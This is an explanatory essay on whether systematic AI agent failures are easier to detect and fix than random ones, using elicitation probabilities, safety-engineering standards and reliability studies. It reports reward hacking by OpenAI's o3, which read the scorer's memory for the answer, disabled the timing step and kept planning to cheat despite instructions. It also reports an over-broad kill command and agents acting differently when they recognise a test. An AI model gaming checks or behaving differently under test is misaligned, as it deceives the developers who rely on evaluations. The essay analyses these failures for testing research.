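# Whether systematic AI agent failures are easier to find and fix than random ones

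## What makes an AI agent's failure systematic or random?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in a series of steps, with a language model choosing each step. People use agents to repair software, search the web, handle customers' requests and run experiments. Agents can fail, sometimes with serious consequences, so developers test them before release and try to fix the failures they find.

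A systematic failure has a stable cause in the agent's training or design and recurs under the same conditions, though not necessarily in every run. For example, an agent may have learned to break a rule when the rule blocks its task. A random failure comes from chance variation between runs and has no specific recurring trigger. Systematic failures may be easier to find and fix because they recur, but that depends on how often they recur, in which circumstances, and whether anyone tests those circumstances.

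### Why two runs of the same agent differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) treat an agent as a model plus a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. At each step, the model receives the record of everything so far and produces a response, which may include reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment returns a result, such as the output of a command. The scaffold then adds the response and the result to the record before the next step.

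A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw ranges. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the agent is not deterministic in practice, because rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences.

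Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agents' results vary between runs on 500 software-repair tasks. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running every combination ten times. The score from a single pass over the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation. Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Because each run then built on its own earlier output, small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. It therefore solved more than a third of the tasks on some attempts but not others, so whether it can do those tasks or fails at them has no yes-or-no answer.

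### Slips and violations

Failures can also be classified by what the agent was doing when it failed. This distinction comes from the psychologist James Reason, who sorted people's unsafe acts by intention. In his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a slip or lapse is an action that did not go as planned, while a mistake is an action that went as planned but followed a bad plan. A companion chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, adds the violation, in which a person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without malice, but does not intend the bad outcome. Reason (1995) argued in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error have different mechanisms and call for different remedies.

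For agents, a coarser version of Reason's classification is enough. A slip here is an action that goes wrong although the agent was trying to do the right thing, so the term covers Reason's slips, lapses and mistakes. A violation is an action the agent chooses even though it breaks a rule or limit the agent was given.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model failure that was probably a slip. A model working on a shared computing system found that stuck processes were making its commands hang. It issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. OpenAI lists the episode among low-severity misaligned actions, but on the facts given, it looks more like the model had a legitimate aim and used far too broad a command.

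The best-documented case of a violation is in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by cheating on the task. It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast piece of numerical code. The program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step the scorer needed to time it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. On another task, METR added explicit instructions not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in a majority of runs. METR (2026) also reported cheating in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold.

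Nobody can observe an agent's intention directly, so classifying its failures depends on indirect evidence, such as the reasoning the model writes out, its answers to questions afterwards, or the effort it spends getting around a barrier. This evidence is sometimes inconclusive. One of METR's tasks allowed only a few programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the restriction for a better score or had merely lost track of it, and left the task out of its count.

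Slips, like violations, can be systematic. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, held that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. In his railway example, British studies of trains passing red signals found that a very large share of the incidents occurred at a small number of signals, which points to badly placed or hard-to-see signals more than to careless drivers. A driver who misses such a signal has made a slip with a stable cause. Agents make slips of this kind too. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training aimed at this weakness helped. Forgetting an instruction is a slip, and long runs are a recurring condition that makes it more likely.

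Violations can be intermittent. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. On some wagons the coupling was too short to fasten unless the buffers were compressed, so the only immediate way to do the job was to break the rule. Reason calls such violations situational, because they occur when the rule blocks the work and otherwise need not occur. o3's cheating also became intermittent in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication of METR's finding. Another language model judged that o3 cheated in all ten runs of one task, and in three of ten after the experimenter added an instruction about the situation. Samples of ten are small, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

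### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People who expect systematic failures to be easy to catch often call them reproducible. "Reproducible" can mean at least three things, and a failure can be reproducible in one sense but not the others.

A failure can be called systematic because it has a stable cause or because it happens in every run. o3's cheating had a stable cause but occurred in only three runs out of ten. OpenAI similarly warned that replaying a situation in which its model had misbehaved might not reproduce the misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environment was imperfect.

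The remaining property, being easy to trigger on purpose, depends as much on what the tester knows as on the agent. Suppose an agent deletes a backup every time it meets a particular combination of a full disk, an expired password and an ambiguous file name. The failure has a stable cause and happens in every run where the combination occurs, but a tester who has never thought of the combination cannot produce it deliberately. A purely random failure, by contrast, may be quite easy to produce. If an agent garbles one command in a hundred runs whatever the task, a few hundred runs will very probably show the failure, though the tester cannot predict which run it will occur in.

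### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a query quantifies these differences. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define it as the probability that an output sampled from the model for that query shows a given behaviour, and they use it to predict rare failures from small tests. In principle, one can measure it by sampling many outputs for the same query and counting how many show the behaviour. They found that many queries have non-zero probabilities below 0.01, including queries that the model refuses nearly every time.

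The idea applies to agents if we replace the query with a context and the output with a whole run. A context, written x, is everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, instructions, tools, history and surroundings. The elicitation probability p(x) is the chance that one run in context x shows the failure. We exclude the random draws from x because including them, along with the exact state of the hardware, would make every p(x) either 0 or 1, and no failure would count as random.

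A random failure has a low, nearly flat p(x), so the risk is about the same in every context. A systematic failure has a concentrated p(x), high in some contexts and close to zero elsewhere, like the red signals. METR's figures on cheating by o3 fit this pattern. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large suite of software tasks. On a second suite, RE-Bench, METR counted 39 cheating runs out of 128, all on three tasks: 21 of 21 runs on one, 12 of 28 on another and 6 of 24 on the last. (METR read every run on those three tasks but only the suspiciously high-scoring runs on the others, so it may have missed some cheating there.) Flatness is a matter of degree, since even chance errors are presumably more common on hard tasks than on easy ones, and there is no clear cutoff between a slightly uneven p(x) and a concentrated one.

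Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same few tasks and the other fails anywhere, by chance. They propose an outcome consistency score: for each task, take the success rate s over repeated runs, compute (2s − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that always fails 10 tasks out of 100 and always passes the rest has an accuracy of 90% and a consistency of 1. A second agent that fails every task one time in ten also has 90% accuracy, but its consistency is 0.64. The score is useful, but it measures variation between runs (as does the statistician's split of error into bias and variance), not whether failures have a stable cause. A third agent that fails 20 tasks half the time and never fails the others has the same 90% accuracy and a consistency of 0.8. Its score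 is lower than the first agent's even though its failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. So although Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested, the models' failures are not necessarily mostly random.

Chance early in a run can also hide a stable cause of failure later on. Suppose an agent reaches a blocked permission in only one run out of twenty, because most runs take another route, but breaks the rule nine times out of ten when it gets there. Measured from the start of the task, p(x) is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which looks like an occasional glitch, but it is 0.9 when measured from the moment of the block. This situation is probably common because runs diverge so early, and a tester who can restart the agent from the middle of a run will see such failures much more often than one who only repeats the task from the start.

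### What tests measure

Let D(x) be the share of real use that takes place in context x. The deployment rate, meaning the share of real-use runs that show the failure, is then a weighted sum over all contexts:

deployment rate = Σ D(x) · p(x)

Tests have their own mix of contexts, T(x), and the agent may not act in a test as it would in real use. Let q(x) be the elicitation probability under test. The share of test runs that show the failure is

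detection rate = Σ T(x) · q(x)

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the mix of situations in the test runs. Two agents each fail in 0.05% of real runs. A rule blocks the systematic agent's task in one real run out of a thousand, and the agent fails in half of those runs and no others. The random agent fails in 0.05% of runs in every context, tested or not. A developer gives each agent 1,000 test runs.

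| Test runs | Expected failures, systematic | Expected failures, random |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as real use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only blocked tasks | 500 | 0.5 |
| No blocked tasks | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only blocked tasks, but q is 0.01 there | 10 | 0.5 |

The random failure is equally hard to see in every row, while the systematic one ranges from impossible to miss to impossible to find. The agent's behaviour in real use is the same in all of them.

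Tests can therefore mislead in three ways. If p(x) is below 1, a run may succeed even when the test uses exactly the right context. T may differ from D, so that the tests omit or under-represent the contexts where the failure occurs. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data reduces this mismatch but cannot keep up with changes in use over time. And q may differ from p, for instance because the agent recognises the test. A test that the agent can tell apart from real use is strictly a different context, so one could account for this difference in T instead of using a separate q. Keeping q separate better reflects the tester's belief that the test has reproduced x.

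The last two problems account for the entire gap between the rates:

deployment rate − detection rate = Σ [D(x) − T(x)] · p(x) + Σ T(x) · [p(x) − q(x)]

More runs of the same tests reduce the luck involved in a p(x) below 1. They do nothing to either term on the right.

An evaluation is a set of test runs with a scoring rule, and its designer fixes T(x) in advance. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or other models, for inputs that make the system fail. A red-teamer changes T(x) along the way, moving it towards contexts where q(x) seems high, which helps only if q(x) is much higher in some contexts than in others. A fix is any change to the model, or to the instructions, tools and safeguards around it, that aims to lower the deployment rate. Further training typically aims to lower p(x). Reason preferred to address human error by changing the conditions of work, which for an agent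 means making the dangerous contexts rarer or removing the opportunity to fail. For cheating, METR similarly suggests patching the flaw in the scoring code rather than punishing the model for using it. After any fix, the developer usually reruns the old tests. A better result means that the test failure rate, Σ T(x) · q(x), has fallen, but the deployment rate, Σ D(x) · p(x), may not have.

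## Why would systematic failures be easier to find and fix?

People who are optimistic about systematic failures usually grant that these failures can do harm. They argue that developers can look for, study and change a stable cause, whereas they can learn little from a chance error beyond how often such errors occur on average. The full argument has five premises.

1. A systematic failure recurs, because its cause persists between runs. How far this reassures anyone depends on whether agents' failures are mostly systematic or mostly random.
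2. What recurs will show up in tests. Developers can run an agent thousands of times before release, and red-teamers can steer those runs towards trouble. This premise depends on how many runs it takes to catch a failure that happens only sometimes, whether tests can find a failure that appears only in certain contexts, and what happens when the agent recognises a test.
3. What shows up can be traced to a cause. A developer who can produce a failure at will can change one element of the context at a time until the failure stops. Experiments in which auditors hunt for behaviours that other researchers planted in a model, mostly behaviours tied to certain contexts, help to check this.
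4. A cause can be removed, by further training or by changing the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model. The doubt here is whether a fix removes the failure or only its appearance in tests.
5. One repair serves every copy. All copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's responses), so nobody has to correct each copy separately, as an employer has to retrain each employee. The same doubt about fixes applies, since a repair that works only under test conditions is equally useless in every copy.

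If all five premises hold, each round of testing and repair should reduce the number of systematic failures and leave the number of random ones roughly unchanged. Developers should also catch most systematic failures before users encounter them, so looking at where people first noticed the real failures of 2025 and 2026 is a way to test the whole argument.

If testing misses a systematic failure, it may still show up in real use, and the developer can trace and fix it then. Because the argument allows for late discovery, it is much stronger for failures that do little harm than for those that do serious harm. If an agent tends to mislabel spreadsheet columns, it hardly matters whether the developer learns of it in testing or from the first hundred complaints, but if it tends to delete databases, the first complaint will come after data has been lost.

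### Riflemen, algorithms and regression tests

The simplest precedent comes from marksmanship. In *Using constant error and variable error*, Schmidt, Lee and colleagues reproduce a 1951 comparison of two riflemen by Alphonse Chapanis, a pioneer of human factors research. Rifleman A's shots scatter widely around the centre of the target, while B's land close together but away from the centre. Chapanis considered B much the better shot, because a small adjustment to the sights would bring B's shots to the centre, and no adjustment would do the same for A.

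Constant error is the average displacement of the shots from the target, and variable error is their spread around that average. Measured along one dimension, the two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = (constant error)² + (variable error)²

Suppose B has a constant error of 10 cm and a variable error of 1 cm, while A has a constant error of 1 cm and a variable error of 10 cm. Both have a mean squared error of 101. Correcting the sights removes the constant error, which lowers B's mean squared error to 1 but A's only to 100. Practice also seems to reduce constant error first. According to Schmidt and colleagues, constant error often changes quickly in a learner's first several trials and then stays near zero, so variable error is the better measure of what further practice achieves.

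But B's error is unusually easy to find and fix, because it affects every shot, the marksman can see it on the target, and adjusting the sights removes it without disturbing anything else. A rifle that shoots 10 cm to the left only when the wind comes from the east would be harder to correct. The cause is just as stable, but practice on calm days will never reveal it, and a marksman who corrects the sights for an east wind will miss whenever the wind isn't from the east. An agent that breaks rules only when they block its task is more like this rifle.

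A closer precedent is *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019), in which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compared two of his own studies of racial discrimination. He argued that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to discover and correct than discrimination by a person. In the earlier study, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which had distinctively black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The study took months and required a bank of fictitious applicants and phone numbers for employers to call. It revealed bias on average but could not identify any one firm as responsible.

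The later study, with Ziad Obermeyer and others, examined an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had measured sickness by health spending. Because society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill black patients were. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of black patients who got extra help. The researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's outputs by race across hundreds of thousands of patients. They then built a prototype without it, as did the manufacturer. Mullainathan contrasted this with implicit bias training for people, which seems to have a modest effect at best.

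All five premises held in this case, so it supports the optimists about as well as any case could. But the circumstances helped a great deal. The bias ran through the algorithm's ordinary decisions, so nobody had to guess which unusual context would reveal it. The algorithm could not recognise an audit and behave better during it. The cause was one design choice, which the researchers could name and replace. The case also shows that people may not find a failure early even when it is easy to find. The algorithm had affected roughly a hundred million people by the time of the column.

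Mullainathan's optimism depended on what he called "proper regulation". He wanted developers to store the data they use to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it, but he wrote that neither arrangement existed. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly claimed that algorithms make discrimination far easier to detect, but expected them to promote equity only with the right safeguards. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a repair. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who led a study of 19 vendors of hiring software, told Fortune (2019) that vendors could point to rising diversity figures, but that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones. Fixing an agent likewise requires a measure of correct behaviour that the fix itself does not distort.

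Programmers use the optimists' reasoning whenever they debug. Given a bug report, a programmer looks for an input that triggers the bug every time, removes the parts of the input that don't matter, then finds and fixes the faulty code. Programmers keep the input as a regression test and rerun it after every later change to check that the bug hasn't returned. This works well because an ordinary program usually gives the same output for the same input, so one failing run is enough to demonstrate the bug and one passing run is good evidence that it's fixed. With an agent, one passing run is weak evidence. If an agent fails in 30% of runs in some context, it will pass a single test there 70% of the time without any repair.

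### Why safety engineers put no number on systematic failures

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns, railway signals and medical devices have used the words "random" and "systematic" for decades. Their general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic systems that perform a safety function, such as an interlock that stops a rotating blade when someone lifts the cover.

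In *Systematic and random error in systems*, Ladkin (2018) quotes the standard's definitions of random hardware failure and systematic failure. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure is related deterministically to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Every failure of a safety-related system is one or the other, and software does not physically degrade, so every software failure counts as systematic.

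Parts of this tradition support the optimists. According to a note to the definition, engineers can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause, which is the idea behind a reproducible test. *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* quotes a related standard, IEC 61511, as saying that a systematic failure can be eliminated once detected, while a random hardware failure cannot. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* reports that the committee that defined the two categories thought a change could permanently fix a systematic failure, and excluded such failures from failure-rate calculations.

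The definitions also contain the main objection. Random hardware failures occur at fairly stable rates as components wear out, so engineers can predict how often they will happen, though not when. Engineers cannot accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. According to the note from IEC 61511, a systematic failure can be eliminated only "after being detected", and the argument about agents is largely about whether their systematic failures are detected.

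The standard's numerical targets reflect this. It grades safety functions by "safety integrity level". A function that acts only occasionally must fail dangerously in fewer than one in ten of the times it is needed to meet level 1, and fewer than one in 10,000 to meet level 4. Engineers can calculate how much wear contributes to these figures. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) explains that the standard deliberately gives no probability for design faults, in hardware or software. Instead, the standard uses a non-numerical grade, "systematic capability", which indicates how suitable a component is for a function at a given level. Ladkin calls the policy controversial.

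Developers earn a higher grade mainly by working more rigorously. In its basic guide, the IEC (2004) wrote that these systems are too complex for all possible behaviour to be tested in practice, though testing remains essential. The headings in its later survey of techniques (IEC, 2010) reflect the same attitude, with one annex on the "control" of random hardware failures and another on the "avoidance" of systematic ones. Engineers add spares because they expect parts to break, but they try to keep design faults out from the start because they do not trust themselves to find every fault afterwards.

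A British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, summarised by the IEC (2022), provides some evidence for this caution. The investigators traced the primary cause of each incident to a stage in the system's life.

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

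The large share of failures traced to the specification matters because testers usually derive their tests from it. If its writers never considered a situation, the testers have no particular reason to try it. The same can happen with agents when the people who write the instructions also write the tests. The sample is small, though, and because it contains only failures that reached the plant, it cannot show how many specification errors the tests caught.

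IEC 61508's categories do not match the distinction between systematic and random agent failures. If random sampling leads an agent to garble a command, the standard classifies the failure as systematic because no hardware broke.

Even in conventional software, systematic failures can involve chance. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the common inference that statistics have no place in the analysis of software failures. A program that fails on an input will always fail on that input, but the input may arrive at random. In the notation used for agents, p(x) is then either 0 or 1 in every context, and the deployment rate Σ D(x) · p(x) is the share of use that falls in contexts where p(x) is 1. If nobody can predict when those contexts will occur, the fault looks to users like an occasional glitch, even though it is deterministic.

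### Bugs that vanish on a second try

Jim Gray examined how often this happens in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). He analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem computers, which were designed to keep running when parts of them failed. About a third of the 166 failures were recurring problems in new products. He excluded those, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate. Of the remaining 107 failures, software accounted for 25% and system administration for 42%.

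Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software have transient effects, so a program that restarts from a clean state and tries again will usually succeed. He called these faults Heisenbugs, because they tend to disappear when a programmer looks at them. He called faults that repeat on every retry Bohrbugs, because they are solid, like Bohr's model of the atom. Typical Heisenbugs depend on a temporary device fault, full storage, a lost signal, or two processes accessing the same data in an unlucky order. The faulty code is still there on the second attempt, but it works because the conditions are slightly different.

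Gray tested the conjecture on Tandem's spooler, a program that manages queued output such as print jobs. The spooler ran as pairs of processes. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. In the error logs of several dozen systems, only one of 132 software faults was a Bohrbug. This was his only such experiment, and it covered a single program built for this sort of recovery. He also cited a study of an IBM operating system, in which recovery routines covered about 90% of the faults in system software and kept the system running in 76% of the cases they handled. Recovery routines are not the same as simple retries, but the lower success rate suggests that the one-in-132 figure does not apply generally.

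The spooler result supports the optimists on one point. Gray attributed the scarcity of Bohrbugs to design reviews, quality assurance, trial releases and months or years of use, which had already removed them, as the second premise predicts for any fault that recurs on every retry. The remaining faults had equally stable causes but complicated triggers, and Gray wrote that these may elude a programmer for years of execution. So as developers test more thoroughly, a larger share of the remaining failures should be hard to reproduce. Someone who looked only at those failures could easily mistake them for random errors.

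Gray also noticed that a programmer's attempt to study a Heisenbug may make the bug disappear by changing the timing or the state of the machine. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates a similar problem, though the mechanism is very different.

Later research gives a less lopsided picture. In *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) classified faults in the on-board software of 18 space missions of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They distinguished Bohrbugs, which testers can easily isolate and remove, from Mandelbugs, which appear to behave chaotically. A substantial minority of the faults were Mandelbugs. These are harder to detect in testing, but Grottke and colleagues note that they may not need correcting, because a simple retry may work. The contrast with Tandem's spooler is less surprising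 given that Grottke and colleagues classified faults found across many missions, whereas Gray counted the errors that still occurred in a program his company's customers used every day.

How often a fault causes trouble matters as much as whether it repeats. Gray cites Edward Adams's study of IBM's software, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), for the conclusion that most bugs have a very slim chance of "rediscovery", meaning that once one customer has run into a bug, other customers are unlikely to. Gray himself guessed that about one bug per thousand lines survives all the testing, which meant several thousand bugs in Tandem's four million lines of code.

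Suppose a system contains 4,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 1,000 years of operation on average. The system then fails about four times a year. Every failure has a definite cause, and a good programmer may be able to trace and remove that cause. But removing one fault only lowers the rate from 4 failures a year to 3.999. All five premises can therefore be true of every fault that programmers find, even though fixing those faults hardly improves the system.

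Whether this is a problem for agents depends on how their failures are distributed. If a few stable habits cause most of the harm, finding and fixing them helps a lot. METR's results on o3's cheating seem to fit this pattern. If agents mostly fail through thousands of unrelated combinations of circumstances, fixing failures one at a time will be slow, even when each cause is clear. An intermediate case is a habit with one cause and many triggers. Training might remove such a habit everywhere, or only for the triggers the developer happened to include.

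### Retries and votes

One advantage of random errors is that people can reduce them without understanding them. If an agent fails by chance, it can try again, or several runs can vote on the answer. If each run fails independently with probability p in a given context, a majority of three runs fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. If a reliable checker can recognise a failure and start a fresh run, three attempts all fail with probability p³.

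Here is how three hypothetical agents would do. Each fails in 10% of single runs, averaged over 100 equally common tasks.

| Agent | Single run | Majority of three runs | Three tries with a reliable checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every task one time in ten | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Always fails the same 10 tasks | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fails the same 20 tasks half the time | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |

Neither retries nor voting helps the agent that always fails the same ten tasks, because its failures stop only when someone finds and fixes the cause. The agent that fails 20 tasks half the time also has failures with a stable cause, but retries remove three quarters of them. Whether retries work depends on p, the probability of failure in the particular context, and they leave the cause in place. This is also why they worked on Gray's Heisenbugs. Voting increases failures where p is above one half.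 For example, taking the majority of three runs raises a failure probability of 0.9 to about 0.97. Measurements of voting over repeated answers from language models can show how often such cases arise.

In one design that Gray describes, two processors execute the same instructions in lockstep, so if one breaks, the other carries on. This protects against hardware faults but not programming bugs, because both processors reach the bug together and fail in the same way. Copies of an agent make different random draws, but they share the same p(x). Adding copies averages out the draws but leaves the shared tendency in place.

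Retries can even increase violations. Suppose a rule blocks every honest way of passing an automatic check, and the agent breaks the rule in 30% of runs. Only the rule-breaking runs pass, so an operator who runs the agent until it passes, up to five times in total, will get a rule-breaking result in 83% of cases (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A retry also comes too late when the failure cannot be undone, such as a deleted backup or a leaked password, unless the checker can intervene before the agent acts.

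A successful retry also removes much of the reason to investigate the fault. Not investigating may be sensible when the fault is rare and harmless. It is less sensible when the fault recurs and occasionally does serious damage, because the operator sees only a slightly slower system and the cause remains unfixed.

### One repair for every copy

The idea that one fix can repair every copy also has a mixed record in conventional software. Gray reports a Tandem study in which a high percentage of outages came from known bugs, for which fixes existed but the affected customers had not installed them. These customers had reason to be reluctant, because new products contributed a third of all outages and maintenance caused a third of the rest. Gray points out that the data supported two contradictory rules, which were never to change a working system and to change it as soon as possible. The study's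 compromise for software was to install a fix promptly only if the bug was causing outages, and otherwise to wait for a major release and test it carefully.

AI developers that run a model on their own servers have one advantage in that they can replace it for all users at once, without waiting for each user to install an update. This replacement does not change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, or the instructions and tools that customers have built around the model.

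Fixing a failure can still introduce new ones, and shared weights may increase that risk. A programmer can often correct one line without changing the rest of the program, but further training adjusts weights that affect the model's behaviour in many contexts. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item, so a long record of failure-free operation strictly applies only to the old version. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains a model to stop one failure replaces every copy with a new model, and the old test results apply to it only as far as the two models behave alike.

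## Are agents' failures mostly systematic or mostly random?

The case for optimism about systematic failures is strongest if most failures are systematic. The most direct attempt to find out whether they are is *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), from a research fellowship run by the AI developer Anthropic. It found that the longer models reason and act, the less consistent their errors become from one run to the next. But a failure can vary between runs and still have a stable cause, so this is weaker evidence of randomness than it first appears.

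### Squared bias plus variance

Hägele and colleagues split error in the same way as the comparison of the two riflemen:

error = bias² + variance

Bias corresponds to constant error and variance to the square of variable error, measured over a model's repeated answers instead of a marksman's shots. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, with both sums running over all the questions in a set:

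error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all of its error comes from variation between runs. The measure doesn't depend on how much error there is, so a model can make fewer errors than another and still have a higher error-incoherence.

For example, suppose a question has four options, the right answer is B, and a model answers it 30 times, choosing B 12 times and C 18 times. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The average answer is (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0), and the right answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance between them, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average, which is 0.48. The total error is their sum, 1.2, so the error-incoherence is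 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.4. If the model had spread its 18 wrong answers evenly over A, C and D, the total error would still be 1.2, but the error-incoherence would be 0.6. If it had chosen C all 30 times, the error-incoherence would be 0.

The example uses the Brier score, one of several formulas in the paper. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic formula, which produced similar trends. For software repair, they recorded which of a task's automatic tests the agent's code passed in each run.

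Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied only the conditions under which it answered. On two of their question sets, they showed the model ten different sets of worked examples before the question and sampled three answers with each. These examples are part of the context, so if one set reliably causes wrong answers and the other nine do not, the failure is systematic and has a specific trigger, but the formula counts most of it as variance.

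### Longer runs and less consistent errors

The experiments covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered hard science questions from GPQA and general-knowledge questions from MMLU, fixed software in SWE-bench, and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times. Estimates for a whole question set stabilized at about 30 attempts per question, but estimates for single questions may not have.

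Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer on average. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. How fast it rose differed between models, and o3-mini started lowest and rose fastest.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence. But increasing the reasoning budget, which a user can set, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

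As Qwen3 models increased in size, they became more accurate overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

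They also reported an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by how consistently each seemed to pursue a goal. The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less consistent the second group tended to find it. This is weak evidence about AI because it is based on a few people's impressions.

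Hägele and colleagues inferred that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the optimists' argument would apply to a shrinking share of failures on long tasks.

### What averaging can remove

Averaging should reduce errors that vary between runs, for the same reason that votes and retries do. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question, enough for ten equal, non-overlapping groups of up to 32 answers. They averaged the model's stated probabilities within each group and compared the groups. As the group size E increased, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias did not change.

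In the four-option example above, the error of such an average would be 0.72 + 0.48/E. Averaging 32 answers would reduce the error to 0.735 and error-incoherence from 40% to 2%. This would remove nearly all of the variance but leave more than 60% of the original error.

Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging over repeated attempts is often impractical for agents, because the world usually cannot be reset between attempts. An agent can answer an exam question 32 times and average the answers, but it cannot undo an email to a customer and try again.

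### A violation in half of all runs

For a task that an agent either passes or fails, error-incoherence has a very simple form. Let q be the share of runs in one context that fail, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The formula that Hägele and colleagues used for software tests then gives an error of q, a squared bias of q² and a variance of q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error leaves

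error-incoherence = 1 − q

| Share of runs that fail (q) | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

So on a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence depends only on how often the agent fails, regardless of the cause or the agent's intention. An agent that deliberately breaks a rule in half of its runs scores 50%, and so does an agent that mistypes a command in half of its runs. An agent that breaks the rule in one run out of ten scores 90%, even if it does so for the same reason every time.

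METR's counts of cheating by o3 show how misleading error-incoherence can be. If we treat cheating as the failure, error-incoherence is 0% on the first of three RE-Bench tasks, where o3 cheated in 21 of 21 runs, 57% on the second (12 of 28) and 75% on the third (6 of 24). These differences are no reason to think that o3 was cheating on the first task but making random mistakes on the third.

The logarithmic formula can give an even higher figure. It scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right option, with a tiny correction to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If a model flatly chooses the undesirable option in half of its answers to a two-option question, its error-incoherence by this formula is about 95%. Sonnet 4 came close to this pattern on one question about being disconnected, where it switched between the two options in almost every sample. Hägele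 and colleagues chose the question because its variance was among the highest in the set. Learning that the errors were mostly variance would not do much to reassure a developer who wanted the model never to choose the undesirable option.

Variance alone therefore cannot show whether failures are slips or violations. For example, a model that misreads a table the same way every time has an error-incoherence of 0, even though its errors are not violations.

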